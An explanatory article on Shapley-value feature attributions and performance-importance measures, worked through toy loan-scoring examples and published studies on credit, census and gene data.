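# Causal explanations of machine-learning predictions and performance prediction: where they conflict

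## What is being explained, and what is being predicted?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. Lenders and hospitals use such models to help decide individual cases, and researchers try to help them judge how far to rely on the results in two ways. One is to explain a single output by identifying which inputs made the model give it. An explanation is causal when it supports a claim about what the output would have been if an input had been different. The other is to predict the model's performance, meaning how accurate it will be on one case or across a whole situation such as a new city or a recession. The two can conflict even for the same model and input, although knowing why a model gave an answer seems to help in judging that answer. Much of the disagreement starts with ordinary sentences, such as "income raised your score", that have several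 meanings.

Lenders already produce sentences like that one. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the usual practice in credit risk is to fit whichever model performs best and then compute how much each input contributed to a score. Few loan officers or applicants can interpret the list of numbers, so researchers increasingly use a language model to turn it into prose.

### The loan model

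Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that looks at two things, annual salary and bank balance. With both in thousands of dollars, the rule amounts to

score = income + 5 × balance,

and the lender grants the loan if the score reaches 225. An applicant with an income of 75 and a balance of 25 scores 75 + 125 = 200, so the lender turns her down. Suppose the lender chose the weights 1 and 5 by fitting them to its old loans, in the hope that people with higher scores would be likelier to repay. Repayment is the outcome. The lender learns it months or years after computing the score, and only for the people who got a loan.

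The number 75 in the form's income field is a model input. The applicant's actual salary is a real-world feature, which the input is meant to record. The two usually agree, so people call both "income", but they differ if she mistypes her salary, lies about it, or gets a raise after she sends the form. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses separate symbols for the true feature and the value plugged into the algorithm. This makes it possible to ask what happens when somebody changes the input without changing anything about the applicant.

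### Observing and intervening

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines intervening on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves other causal processes alone. A randomised drug trial aims to do this by using a coin flip to decide who takes the drug, so that education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it.

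In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(X = x) means that someone has set X to x. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where X happens to equal x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone makes X equal x. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) associates the first with seeing (what does a symptom tell us about the disease?) and the second with doing (if I take aspirin, will my headache go away?). A higher level, imagining, covers questions about what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently.

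The loan model shows how large the gap can be. Karimi and colleagues assume that people save 30% of their salary, so that

balance = 0.3 × income + other savings.

Suppose further that the average applicant earns 60, and that other savings average 2 and have nothing to do with salary. The average balance is then 20. Among applicants who happen to earn 75, the average balance is 24.5 and the average score is 75 + 122.5 = 197.5. Now suppose a clerk overwrites the income field with 75 on every form. Balances stay where they were, at 20 on average, and the average score is 175. Writing E for the average:

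E(score | income = 75) = 197.5

E(score | do(income input = 75)) = 175

The missing 22.5 points belong to the savings that tend to come with a good salary. The clerk's pen creates no savings.

### Three causal claims about income

"A higher income raises the score" may be a claim about the income input. If the income field changes from 75 to 85 and the balance stays at 25, the refused applicant's score rises from 200 to 210, which anyone with the formula can check. Averaging the effect over many applicants also requires knowing which inputs usually occur, but not how households or labour markets work. Janzing and colleagues write that "the only causal knowledge needed" is that the inputs cause the output.

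The same words may be a claim about her actual income. If her employer raises her salary to 85, she saves 30% of the extra 10, her balance rises to 28, and her score is 85 + 140 = 225, so she gets the loan. Of the 25 points gained, 10 come through the income input and 15 through the balance. The lender's formula contains no savings rate, so the 15 points depend on an assumption about how people handle a raise. If she spends the extra money instead, her score is only 210.

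Data on past applicants may not reliably show whether that assumption holds. In the toy population, applicants who already earn 75 would have the same average score as applicants whose salary was changed to 75, because salary and savings have no common cause. If wealthy parents had helped some applicants get both a good job and savings, the observed average would overstate the effect of a raise on the score. The claim about actual income can also be true when the claim about the input is false. If a lender deleted the income field and scored people only on their balance, people who received a raise would still eventually get higher scores.

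Finally, a listener may take the explanation to mean that a higher income makes repayment more likely, which is a claim about P(repayment | do(actual income = x)). The formula does not establish this. The lender chose its weights because salary and repayment were correlated in the old records, and that correlation could have different causes. Borrowers may pay the instalments out of their salaries, or steady employment may bring both a good salary and a habit of paying on time. In the second case, a one-off bonus would raise the score without changing the risk of default. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025), which also uses loan default as its example, warns that correlations in training data are not guaranteed to match the causal structure behind them. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) likewise concludes that the effect of switching an input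 on and off while holding the others fixed does not generally show causation in real life.

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, turn the question about the outcome into a quantity. For a feature X, measured in standard deviations from its average, they define the intervention effect as

E(Y | do(X = +1)) − E(Y | do(X = −1)),

where Y is the outcome itself and no model's score appears. They then compare this effect with how heavily a fitted model leans on the feature, in five small artificial systems whose causal structure they know. A feature that the outcome causes turns out to be important to the model, though changing it would leave the outcome alone. In another system a feature affects the outcome only by way of a second feature. The model has the second feature to go on and makes little use of the first, yet changing the first would have a large effect. So the two rankings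 can differ in both directions.

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the difference between what drives a model and what drives the thing it predicts "crucial but easily overlooked". König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) illustrate this difference with a set of diagrams in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*. One has arrows only from the inputs to the prediction, a fuller one adds arrows among the real-world features, and the fullest also includes the outcome. They need the fullest version because they are studying recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a better decision. In an example from *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), an applicant can sometimes raise her credit score by opening dummy credit card accounts, but this doesn't make her better able to repay.

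### Dividing a score among the inputs

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one score. The best-known kind is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to split the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. When applied to a model, the method starts from the score expected when nothing is known about the applicant, reveals her inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected score. The change can depend on which inputs have already been revealed, so the method averages over every possible order.

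Let d be the number of inputs, S any set of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| the number of inputs in S, and v(S) the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. In the form that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give it, the Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ over all S of ( |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

The last bracket is the amount that input i adds when the inputs in S have already been included. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, and each fraction is one half.

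For the refused applicant, let the unknown input keep its usual average (a rival method adjusts it to fit the known one, and can give different answers). Then:

| Known inputs | Expected score |
|---|---|
| none | 60 + 5 × 20 = 160 |
| income only | 75 + 5 × 20 = 175 |
| balance only | 60 + 5 × 25 = 185 |
| both | 75 + 5 × 25 = 200 |

Income adds 15 points whether it comes first (160 to 175) or last (185 to 200), so its Shapley value is 15. The balance adds 25 in either order. Together they make up the 40 points between her score and the average. Order doesn't matter here because the formula only adds. Sarpong and Commey work out an example for a model that multiplies its two inputs, where both inputs are 1 and the comparison point for each is zero. Whichever input comes first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each gets one half.

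Every such number depends on a comparison. If the average applicant earned 90, the same woman, with the same form and score of 200, would get an income attribution of 75 − 90 = −15, and an honest letter would have to state that her income had lowered her score. The attribution of 15 also concerns the income input to the model. Sarpong and Commey caution that most attributions show how the prediction would respond to an intervention on a feature only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state these assumptions. This is compatible with the causal reading that Janzing and colleagues defend, because theirs covers only how the model computes its output from its inputs.

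### Three questions about accuracy

The arithmetic so far has not used any data on who repaid, but measuring accuracy requires it. A loss function assigns a penalty to the mismatch between a model's output and the true outcome, for instance 1 for each approved borrower who defaults and 0 for each who repays. Test data are cases with known outcomes that the developers kept out of training, so that a low average loss on them cannot come from memorising the answers.

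One can then ask which inputs the model's accuracy depends on. A common method shuffles the income column among the test cases, so that each applicant is paired with someone else's income, and measures how much the average loss rises. The Shapley formula can also be used here. In SAGE, a method Sarpong and Commey describe, v(S) is how well the model performs with only the inputs in S, so the formula divides the model's accuracy among the inputs instead of dividing one score.

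Behaviour prediction means forecasting what the model will output on a new case, whether or not that output is correct. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations and then forecast an AI system's decisions on 20 test trials. Loan applicants make the same kind of forecast without thinking of it as one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old whose bank has told her by letter that she would get a loan if she had $10,000 more in her account. She plans to save for two years and apply again. Her plan assumes that the model will treat a 34-year-old as it treats her now, and that a balance above the target works at least as well as the target itself. Both assumptions depend on how the bank's model works, and she cannot check them from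 the letter.

Performance prediction estimates how often a model will be right. *PredictaBoard* (2025) defines a version for single cases, in which a second model, called an assessor, takes a case as input and estimates the probability that the main model's output on it will be valid. Developers train such assessors on the main model's record of successes and failures, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes. Another version covers whole situations, such as estimating what share of approved borrowers will repay in a city where the lender has never worked. Old test data can be used for this only to the extent that borrowers there resemble the old ones, both in their finances and in how those finances relate to repayment.

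Someone who has the loan formula can predict its behaviour perfectly without knowing how many approved borrowers will default. An auditor who sees only the default rate can know the lender's accuracy but cannot predict the next applicant's score. Researchers therefore test these skills separately. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews some studies that check whether an explanation helps people simulate a model and others that check whether it helps them notice the model's errors.

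Suppose the refused applicant receives a letter saying "your income raised your score". This is true, by 15 points relative to the average applicant, but she might conclude more than the letter supports. It doesn't show that using income makes the model more accurate, because the weight on income could be an accident of a small batch of old loans and add only noise. It also doesn't mean that her neighbour, who earns 80, will score higher than she did; the neighbour has 10 in the bank and scores 130. Nor does it show that the lender has probably judged her correctly, or that its model would do well in the next city, because the letter draws on no repayment records. People do make that last kind of inference. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users who found a language model's reasoning helpful tended to believe that its answer was correct, and the more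 convincing the explanations were, the worse users became at spotting wrong answers.

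## Which inputs produced this score?

The refused applicant's Shapley values, 15 for income and 25 for the balance, came from giving each unknown input its overall average. The calculation could instead have used the average among people who share her known inputs. With only her income known, the expected score would have been 197.5 instead of 175. This choice can change which input gets the most credit, and researchers have argued over it since at least 2019.

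Write f for the model, x for the inputs of the applicant whose score needs explaining, and X for the inputs of an applicant picked at random. If S is the set of known inputs, x_S holds her values for those inputs and X_rest holds a random applicant's values for all the others. An interventional attribution uses

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

To compute it, a program enters her known values, fills in the other fields from a randomly chosen past applicant, repeats this many times and averages the scores. The borrowed values keep their usual relation to one another but have none to hers. An observational attribution uses

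v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

which averages only over applicants who share her known values. Many papers call the first version marginal and the second conditional. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two value functions agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, which is rare in real data.

Some of the confusion comes from SHAP, the software package that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. According to Janzing and colleagues, its creators, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, defined the values by the observational formula in 2017. That formula was hard to compute, so they used the interventional one as an approximation. Some researchers then tried to improve the approximation, while others decided it was the better definition. There is still no agreed convention. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the observational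 version as standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most widely used open-source packages compute the interventional one.

### Credit for an unused input

Suppose a second lender uses an applicant's income as her score. Its form also asks for her neighbourhood, which a clerk converts into a prosperity rating, but the model doesn't use that rating. Both inputs are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and their correlation is 0.8. One applicant has a 1 on both inputs, so her score is 1. Among people from equally prosperous neighbourhoods, the average income is 0.8.

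| Known inputs | Interventional expected score | Observational expected score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| income only | 1 | 1 |
| neighbourhood only | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, income adds 1 whether it comes first or last, and the neighbourhood adds nothing, so the attributions are 1 and 0. In the observational column, income adds 1 if it comes first but only 0.2 if it comes after the neighbourhood, for an average of 0.6. The neighbourhood adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes last, for an average of 0.4. The observational method therefore assigns 40% of the score to a field that the lender could delete from its program without changing anyone's result.

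Janzing and colleagues use a starker version of this example to prove that a nonzero observational value does not imply that the model depends on the input. Two inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. The model returns the first, so its average output is one half. When both inputs are 1, learning the second alone raises the expected output from one half to 1, because the first must match it. Learning the second after the first adds nothing. The observational method therefore gives each input one quarter, although the model never uses the second.

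Shapley values guarantee that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that this guarantee holds for the function v, which takes a set of known inputs and returns an expected score. In the observational version, v changes when the neighbourhood becomes known, so the neighbourhood counts as a contributor even though the model ignores it. People who read an attribution usually want the guarantee to hold for the model f, so that an input the model ignores gets zero. This requirement is now called the dummy axiom, and only the interventional version satisfies it.

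Their positive argument builds on the point that a model's inputs cause its output, however the real-world features affect one another. Overwriting some fields on every form leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, which gives

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The right-hand side is the interventional formula. On this view, it is not an approximation, and replacing it with the observational formula changes the question being answered.

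### The case for conditioning

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) defend the observational formula by arguing that v(S) should be a good estimate of the score for someone who knows only the inputs in S. The conditional average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Someone who knows only that the applicant lives in a prosperous area should guess a score of 0.8, and guessing 0 would ignore useful information. The neighbourhood's 0.4 is then a reasonable measure of how much an observer can learn about the score from it, but it is harder to defend as a measure of what the model used. Aas and colleagues themselves write that assigning a nonzero value to a feature with no influence on the prediction "would be very odd".

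Both sides ran simulations, and each side's results favoured its own definition. Aas and colleagues generated data with three or ten inputs and compared SHAP's shortcut with several ways of estimating the conditional averages. In a test with ten inputs from skewed distributions, the shortcut's average error was 1.182 and the best alternative's was 0.199. But they took the observational values as the truth, so the test shows how well each method approximates those values, not whether that definition is right. Janzing and colleagues used linear models, took each input's weight times its distance from the average as the truth, and found that interventional values came closer to it. For a linear model that product is the interventional value, so this result was almost guaranteed.

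A more serious objection to the interventional method is that it feeds the model combinations of inputs that never occur. If a form asks for age and years of work experience, the method will sometimes pair a 22-year-old's age with someone else's 30 years of experience. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call such mixtures splices and show some made from images of handwritten digits, with a few pixels from one digit and the rest from another. Nobody trained the model on inputs like these, so its outputs for them may be erratic, and the interventional method includes those outputs in its averages.

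How much this matters depends on the model. The first lender's formula, income plus five times the balance, gives an unsurprising score for any pair of numbers, and its interventional attributions depend only on the average of each input. A neural network can give sensible scores to every real applicant but strange scores to impossible ones, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience.

Frye and colleagues tested the objection on a task where they knew the right explanation. They generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy copies of the opposite value. They fitted a model that identified the outliers with 100% accuracy, then used each method to explain why a given point was an outlier. A correct explanation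 had to give the five largest attributions to the five reversed features. About a quarter of the interventional explanations failed this test when there was very little noise, and about two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Observational explanations failed far less often at every noise level.

This happens because splicing a point whose switch is 0 with a point whose switch is 1 creates a new outlier, so the method compares the real outlier with many artificial ones. This test is fairer than the two sets of simulations, because the standard for a correct explanation doesn't come from either formula. But it uses a model built to detect unusual combinations, and splicing is likely to do the most damage with that kind of model.

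The choice can also matter on real lending data. Aas and colleagues fitted a model to predict default from mortgage customers' bank transactions, using 28 inputs that summarised a year of account activity. They then sorted the inputs into twelve groups of related measures. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted probability of default the most under the observational method lowered it the most under SHAP's shortcut. A loan officer would draw opposite conclusions from the two methods. Aas and colleagues trust the observational method because of their simulations, but there is no independent answer to check it against for this customer.

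### Finding a feature that the model was supposed to ignore

Giving credit to unused inputs may be useful when the worry is discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for any change in its output when they switched the sex field alone. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Its overall interventional attribution for sex was zero, but the observational attributions for the two models were similar, and sex still received credit in both.

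The developers had removed the model's reliance on the sex field, but the other fields carried enough of the same information that the predictions barely changed. An auditor who looked only at the interventional result might wrongly conclude that the model no longer relied on sex. As Frye and colleagues explain, if the other inputs determine a person's sex, a developer can replace the field with a formula that reconstructs it from them. The new program never uses the field but gives every real person the same prediction as before.

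Observational attributions can give credit to features that the model never receives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and they deliberately left out body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional attribution of zero but a nonzero observational attribution, because it is correlated with the model's inputs. Including it in the explanation also reduced the observational credit given to the other four features, although the model and its predictions were the same.

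This makes an observational attribution a poor basis for accusing a lender of discrimination. In the neighbourhood example, the lender looks only at income, yet the neighbourhood's attribution is 0.4. It could be the same for a lender that cared about neighbourhoods and used income as a cover. The attribution shows that the score and the neighbourhood are correlated, which an auditor could also find without it, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. To decide whether the lender is discriminating, the auditor needs further evidence, such as whether the lender has a legitimate reason to use income.

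The observational method also cannot distinguish two models that agree on all the usual data. Suppose income and neighbourhood always matched, and one lender scored people by income while another scored them by neighbourhood. Their past decisions would be identical, and the observational method would attribute half of the score to each input for both lenders. But an applicant who moved to a cheaper area and kept her salary would lose points only with the lender that scores by neighbourhood. She could use interventional attributions to tell which lender she was dealing with.

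### Loans and leukaemia genes

Chen and colleagues, including both of SHAP's creators, argue that the right method depends on what the explanation is for. Interventional attributions are "true to the model" and suit a person who wants to know how a particular program works, while observational ones are "true to the data" and suit a scientist who uses the model to study the world. They ran one experiment for each case.

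The first used records from LendingClub, an online lender that matched borrowers with individual investors. Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to predict the log odds of default. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of no default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value, then replaced the top ten with their population averages, one after another in rank order. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one.

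The arithmetic almost guarantees this result. In a logistic regression, the interventional attribution of input i to the log odds is

φ(i) = β(i) × (x(i) − μ(i)),

where β(i) is the input's weight and μ(i) its average. Replacing x(i) with μ(i) lowers the log odds by exactly φ(i), so working down the interventional ranking takes the largest available reduction at every step. The observational ranking spends some of its ten steps on inputs that have little or no weight of their own. The experiment is still a good illustration of why an applicant should care about the difference, since advice to change an unused field would waste her time. It measured only the model's score, however, and not whether anyone repaid a loan. Whether acting on an attribution would also change repayment is a separate matter.

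The second experiment used measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Researchers want to know which genes determine whether a drug works, but nobody knows the true list, so Chen and colleagues simulated the drug responses. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined each patient's response as the sum of those 40 activity levels plus random noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear method that sets many weights to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions.

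Both rankings found more of the 40 genes than chance would, and the observational ranking found more than the interventional one at every position in the list. Genes' expression levels often rise and fall together, and Lasso tends to keep one or two genes from such a group and drop the rest. If it keeps the wrong gene, the interventional method gives the right one zero credit. The observational method spreads credit over the group, so the right gene can still rank high. The dummy axiom is a handicap here because a biologist is not interested in which gene the model happened to use.

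Spreading credit helps avoid missing causes, but it doesn't identify them, because a gene that merely accompanies a causal one also gets a share, just as the neighbourhood did. A few false leads may be acceptable to a laboratory choosing which genes to test next.

Chen and colleagues then got much the same benefit without observational attributions by replacing Lasso with Elastic Net, a related method whose penalty encourages correlated inputs to share weight. Interventional attributions recovered more of the true genes from the Elastic Net model than from the Lasso model, and did about as well as the observational ones had. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop. So even someone who wants to learn about the world may do better to change the model than the attribution method.

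### Adding causes from the real world

The neighbourhood example doesn't explain why income and neighbourhood are correlated. If living in a prosperous area helps people find well-paid work, the neighbourhood contributed to the score through income, but if people with good salaries move to better areas, it did not. In both cases, the observational method gives 0.4 and the interventional method gives 0.

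Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third method that takes the reason into account. Its value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

the same expression that Janzing and colleagues used. The difference lies in what someone sets. Janzing and colleagues change the model's input and leave the applicant as she was. Heskes and colleagues imagine changing the real-world feature, so that everything it causes changes too. Applying their formulas to the neighbourhood example gives four cases:

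| Why the two are correlated | Neighbourhood | Income |
|---|---|---|
| neighbourhood affects income | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| income affects neighbourhood | 0 | 1 |
| something else affects both | 0 | 1 |
| each affects the other | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the first case, moving a person to a better area raises her expected income to 0.8, so the neighbourhood's whole contribution to the score is indirect, through her income. In the second case, the move leaves her expected income at the average of 0, so the expected score does not change.

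The three methods give different results for the refused applicant. In that example, salary affects savings, and nothing else affects both. Setting her salary to 75 gives an expected balance of 24.5 and an expected score of 197.5. Setting her balance to 25, perhaps with a gift, leaves her salary at the average of 60 and gives an expected score of 185. Salary therefore adds 37.5 points if it is set first and 15 if it is set last. The observational calculation also requires the average salary of applicants with a balance of 25, which we assume is 66.

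| Method | Income | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| interventional | 15 | 25 |
| observational | 23.25 | 16.75 |
| causal | 26.25 | 13.75 |

Each row adds up to the same 40 points above the average score. A letter based on the first row would give her balance as the main reason for her score, and a letter based on either of the other rows would give her income. All three rows are correct calculations for the same form and formula.

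Heskes and colleagues argue that causal attributions are closer to how people explain events. They fitted a model to daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared a day in October 2012 with one in December. Both days were about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals for each. Interventional attributions explained both predictions almost entirely by temperature. Causal attributions also included the season, reflecting that 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. The comparison relies on intuition, and Heskes and colleagues say that user studies should check whether practitioners find such explanations helpful.

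When one event clearly comes before another, some researchers prefer to give the earlier one all the credit for its effects. Where the neighbourhood affects income, this asymmetric variant of Shapley values gives 0.8 to the neighbourhood and 0.2 to income. Heskes and colleagues warn that the variant can be unstable. In their example, a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. For an output of 1, the ordinary Shapley values are one quarter each. If an analyst declares that the first input comes before the second, even though neither affects the other, the values change to 0 and one half, respectively.

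The causal method requires knowledge about the world. Heskes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a complete causal model, so they only require the user to group the features, arrange the groups in causal order, and state whether the features within each group influence one another or share an outside cause. This was easy for the bicycles, since the season affects the weather and not the other way round. It is much harder for income and neighbourhood, where the four cases in the table can all produce exactly the same records.

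*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by learning the causal graph from data. It uses the PC algorithm, which infers the possible arrows by testing which features are independent of one another and under what conditions. This can determine the direction of some arrows when there are many features. With only two correlated features, there is no pattern of independence to work from, so the algorithm cannot determine whether the neighbourhood affects income or the reverse. Any mistake in the graph carries over into the attributions.

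Computation is another obstacle, because every additional input doubles the number of sets S. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reduces the computation by following the causal paths in the graph and accumulating the model's sensitivity along them instead of going through the sets. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) divides the credit among the arrows of the graph and then gives each feature the total for the arrows that leave it.

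As the same paper notes, causal Shapley values still explain the model's score. A related method, do-Shapley, replaces the score with the outcome and uses

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

For the loan applicant, only do-Shapley explains repayment. The causal Shapley value of 26.25 for income would be the same even if salary had no effect on repayment.

### Staying near realistic data

Several researchers have looked for a way to keep the interventional method's focus on the model without relying on impossible applicants. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes to set the known inputs, draw the others as usual, and discard every combination that falls outside a realistic region. The attribution then doesn't depend on the model's behaviour outside that region, so a developer cannot change it by tampering with the model there. However, an unused input can again receive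 some credit. In the neighbourhood example, if the program sets the neighbourhood to 1 and discards applicants too poor to live there, the average income of the rest is above 0, so the neighbourhood receives credit even though the model doesn't use it. The amount depends on where the analyst draws the region's boundary.

Drawing that boundary well is difficult even for ordinary tables. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) examines methods that explain a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's outputs on artificial records near the case being explained. When the inputs were strongly correlated, generating each one independently produced many implausible records. Preserving the correlations helped, but both ways of generating records still gave substantial probability to negative values of census variables that cannot be negative. According to the paper, unrealistic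 records don't prove that an explanation is inaccurate, and someone testing a model's robustness may want them, but it is a mistake to present an explanation based on them as a description of how the model treats plausible people.

The observational method avoids impossible records by definition, but it requires estimates of the conditional averages. These are hard to get when there are many inputs, because there may be no past applicant who matches on all the known ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* estimates the averages with large models pretrained on many tables. If the estimates are poor, the attributions will be poor too, and the user has no simple way to notice.

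For images, more complex methods have not clearly produced better explanations. Integrated gradients, a common method, starts from a black image, fades in the real one along a straight line, and adds up how sensitive the classifier is to each pixel along the way. The half-faded images don't look like real photographs, so newer methods use generative models to trace a curved and supposedly more natural path. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, note that these methods also change the starting image, and they tested the two changes separately on three datasets and two classifiers. Straightening the paths while keeping the same endpoints left the explanations as good as before or better. Starting from plain random noise worked at least as well as starting from an image produced by a generative model. Averaging over several noisy starting points ranked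 first among 15 methods on seven of nine quality measures and second on the other two.

The result is strong evidence that the reported gains came from abandoning the black starting image rather than from staying close to real photographs. It is weaker evidence that realism doesn't matter, because some of the nine measures delete or insert pixels and record how the classifier's output changes, so they also rely on unnatural images. These measures give higher scores to explanations that are true to the model in Chen and colleagues' sense.

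These refinements may or may not help the people who read the explanations. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value, including interventional and observational ones, on credit, fraud and other data. They left out causal versions as impractical for systems that must respond within milliseconds. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. In each review, they saw a model's score, either alone or with an explanation from one of the eight versions, and decided whether the case was risky. No version made their decisions more accurate than the score alone, though the explanations made the participants more confident.

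## Can an input move the score without making the model more accurate?

Apart from do-Shapley, the attributions compared above divide up a score, whether or not it is accurate. An input's output importance is how much it moves the score, and its performance importance is how much it contributes to the model's accuracy. An input can move nearly every score without making the scores more accurate. It can also be essential to the model's accuracy even if it has no relation to the outcome.

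### An input that only adds error

Suppose the outcome is a number, such as the amount a borrower pays back, and that

outcome = X1 + noise

score = X1 + 0.5 × X3.

X1 might be income, and X3 might be the last digit of the applicant's phone number, which the model weights because of a coincidence in a small batch of old loans. X1, X3 and the noise are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

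The digit's interventional attribution is 0.5 × X3, so the digit moves the score of every applicant whose digit differs from the average. It also makes the scores less accurate. The prediction error is noise − 0.5 × X3, so including the digit raises the average squared error from 1 to 1.25.

Shuffling the digits gives each applicant another person's digit, which is as irrelevant as her own. The error stays at 1.25, so the permutation importance of X3, the rise in error from shuffling it, is 0. But setting X3 to its average on every form lowers the error to 1. The digit therefore adds 0.25 to the error, and shuffling doesn't reveal this because the shuffled digits add the same amount.

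In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) produced the same pattern with a real learning algorithm. They generated 20 random inputs and an outcome unrelated to any of them, so no model could beat a constant guess. They then trained XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on a small sample. The model overfitted, meaning it learned coincidences that don't recur in new data. Interventional attributions showed that it relied on several of the inputs, even though permutation importance on test data showed that none of them made its predictions more accurate.

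Both results are correct. Molnar and colleagues recommend attributions to find which inputs a model relies on, and permutation importance on test data to find which ones help it with new cases. A developer who saw only the attributions could not tell that this model was worthless, and one who saw only the zero importances might wrongly conclude that the inputs did not affect its scores.

### Four ways to take an input away

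Measures of performance importance compare the model's loss with and without an input. They differ in what "without" means. Write Y for the outcome, f for the model, L for the loss, X_i for the input in question and X_rest for all the others. Then

permutation importance = E[L(Y, f(X_i′, X_rest))] − E[L(Y, f(X_i, X_rest))],

where X_i′ is a value taken from a random applicant. According to Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, which describes a software package for such measures, Leo Breiman introduced this one in 2001. It needs only one trained model and is cheap to compute.

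Conditional permutation importance uses the same formula but draws X_i′ from applicants who share the other inputs. For example, it would replace a 22-year-old's work experience with another 22-year-old's. This avoids the impossible applicants that shuffling creates.

Leave-one-covariate-out ("covariate" is another word for an input) trains a second model, f_rest, that never sees the input:

leave-one-out importance = E[L(Y, f_rest(X_rest))] − E[L(Y, f(X_i, X_rest))].

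SAGE applies the Shapley formula to accuracy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a set S as the reduction in loss compared with giving everyone the average score:

v(S) = E[L(Y, average score)] − E[L(Y, f_S(X_S))].

Here f_S(X_S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. This expectation can again be interventional or observational. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with the observational version but, as with SHAP, their program samples interventionally because that is easier. They acknowledge that this brings the result closer to the model's mechanism and further from the information in each input.

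Leave-one-out and both versions of SAGE detect that the phone digit makes the model less accurate. If the model retrained without the digit is X1, its error is 1, so the leave-one-out importance is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. Both versions of SAGE also give −0.25, because revealing the digit adds 0.25 to the error whether or not the income is already known.

### A bonus that has nothing to do with repayment

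The opposite case is harder to believe. Suppose the amount a borrower can repay depends only on her regular salary, A. The form doesn't ask for that. It asks for last year's total income, which includes any one-off bonus, N, and then asks for the bonus separately:

X1 = A + N (stated income)

X2 = N (bonus)

outcome = A

score = X1 − X2.

The score equals A, so the error is 0. Bonuses are independent of regular salaries, so the size of a bonus alone doesn't help predict repayment. The model uses the bonus only to subtract it from the stated income. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor.

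Let A and N each have a variance of 1, measured in the same units. If someone shuffles the bonuses, the model subtracts another applicant's bonus from each applicant's stated income instead of the applicant's own. The score is then off by the difference between two independent bonuses, and the squared error rises from 0 to 2. Retraining without the bonus raises the error only to 0.5. The best model without the bonus halves the stated income, which is a compromise between using it in full and ignoring it.

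If A and N have bell-shaped (normal) distributions, the other measures are also easy to work out. Here are the results for the two surprising inputs:

| Measure | Phone digit | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| permutation importance | 0 | 2 |
| conditional permutation importance | 0 | 1 |
| leave-one-out importance | −0.25 | 0.5 |
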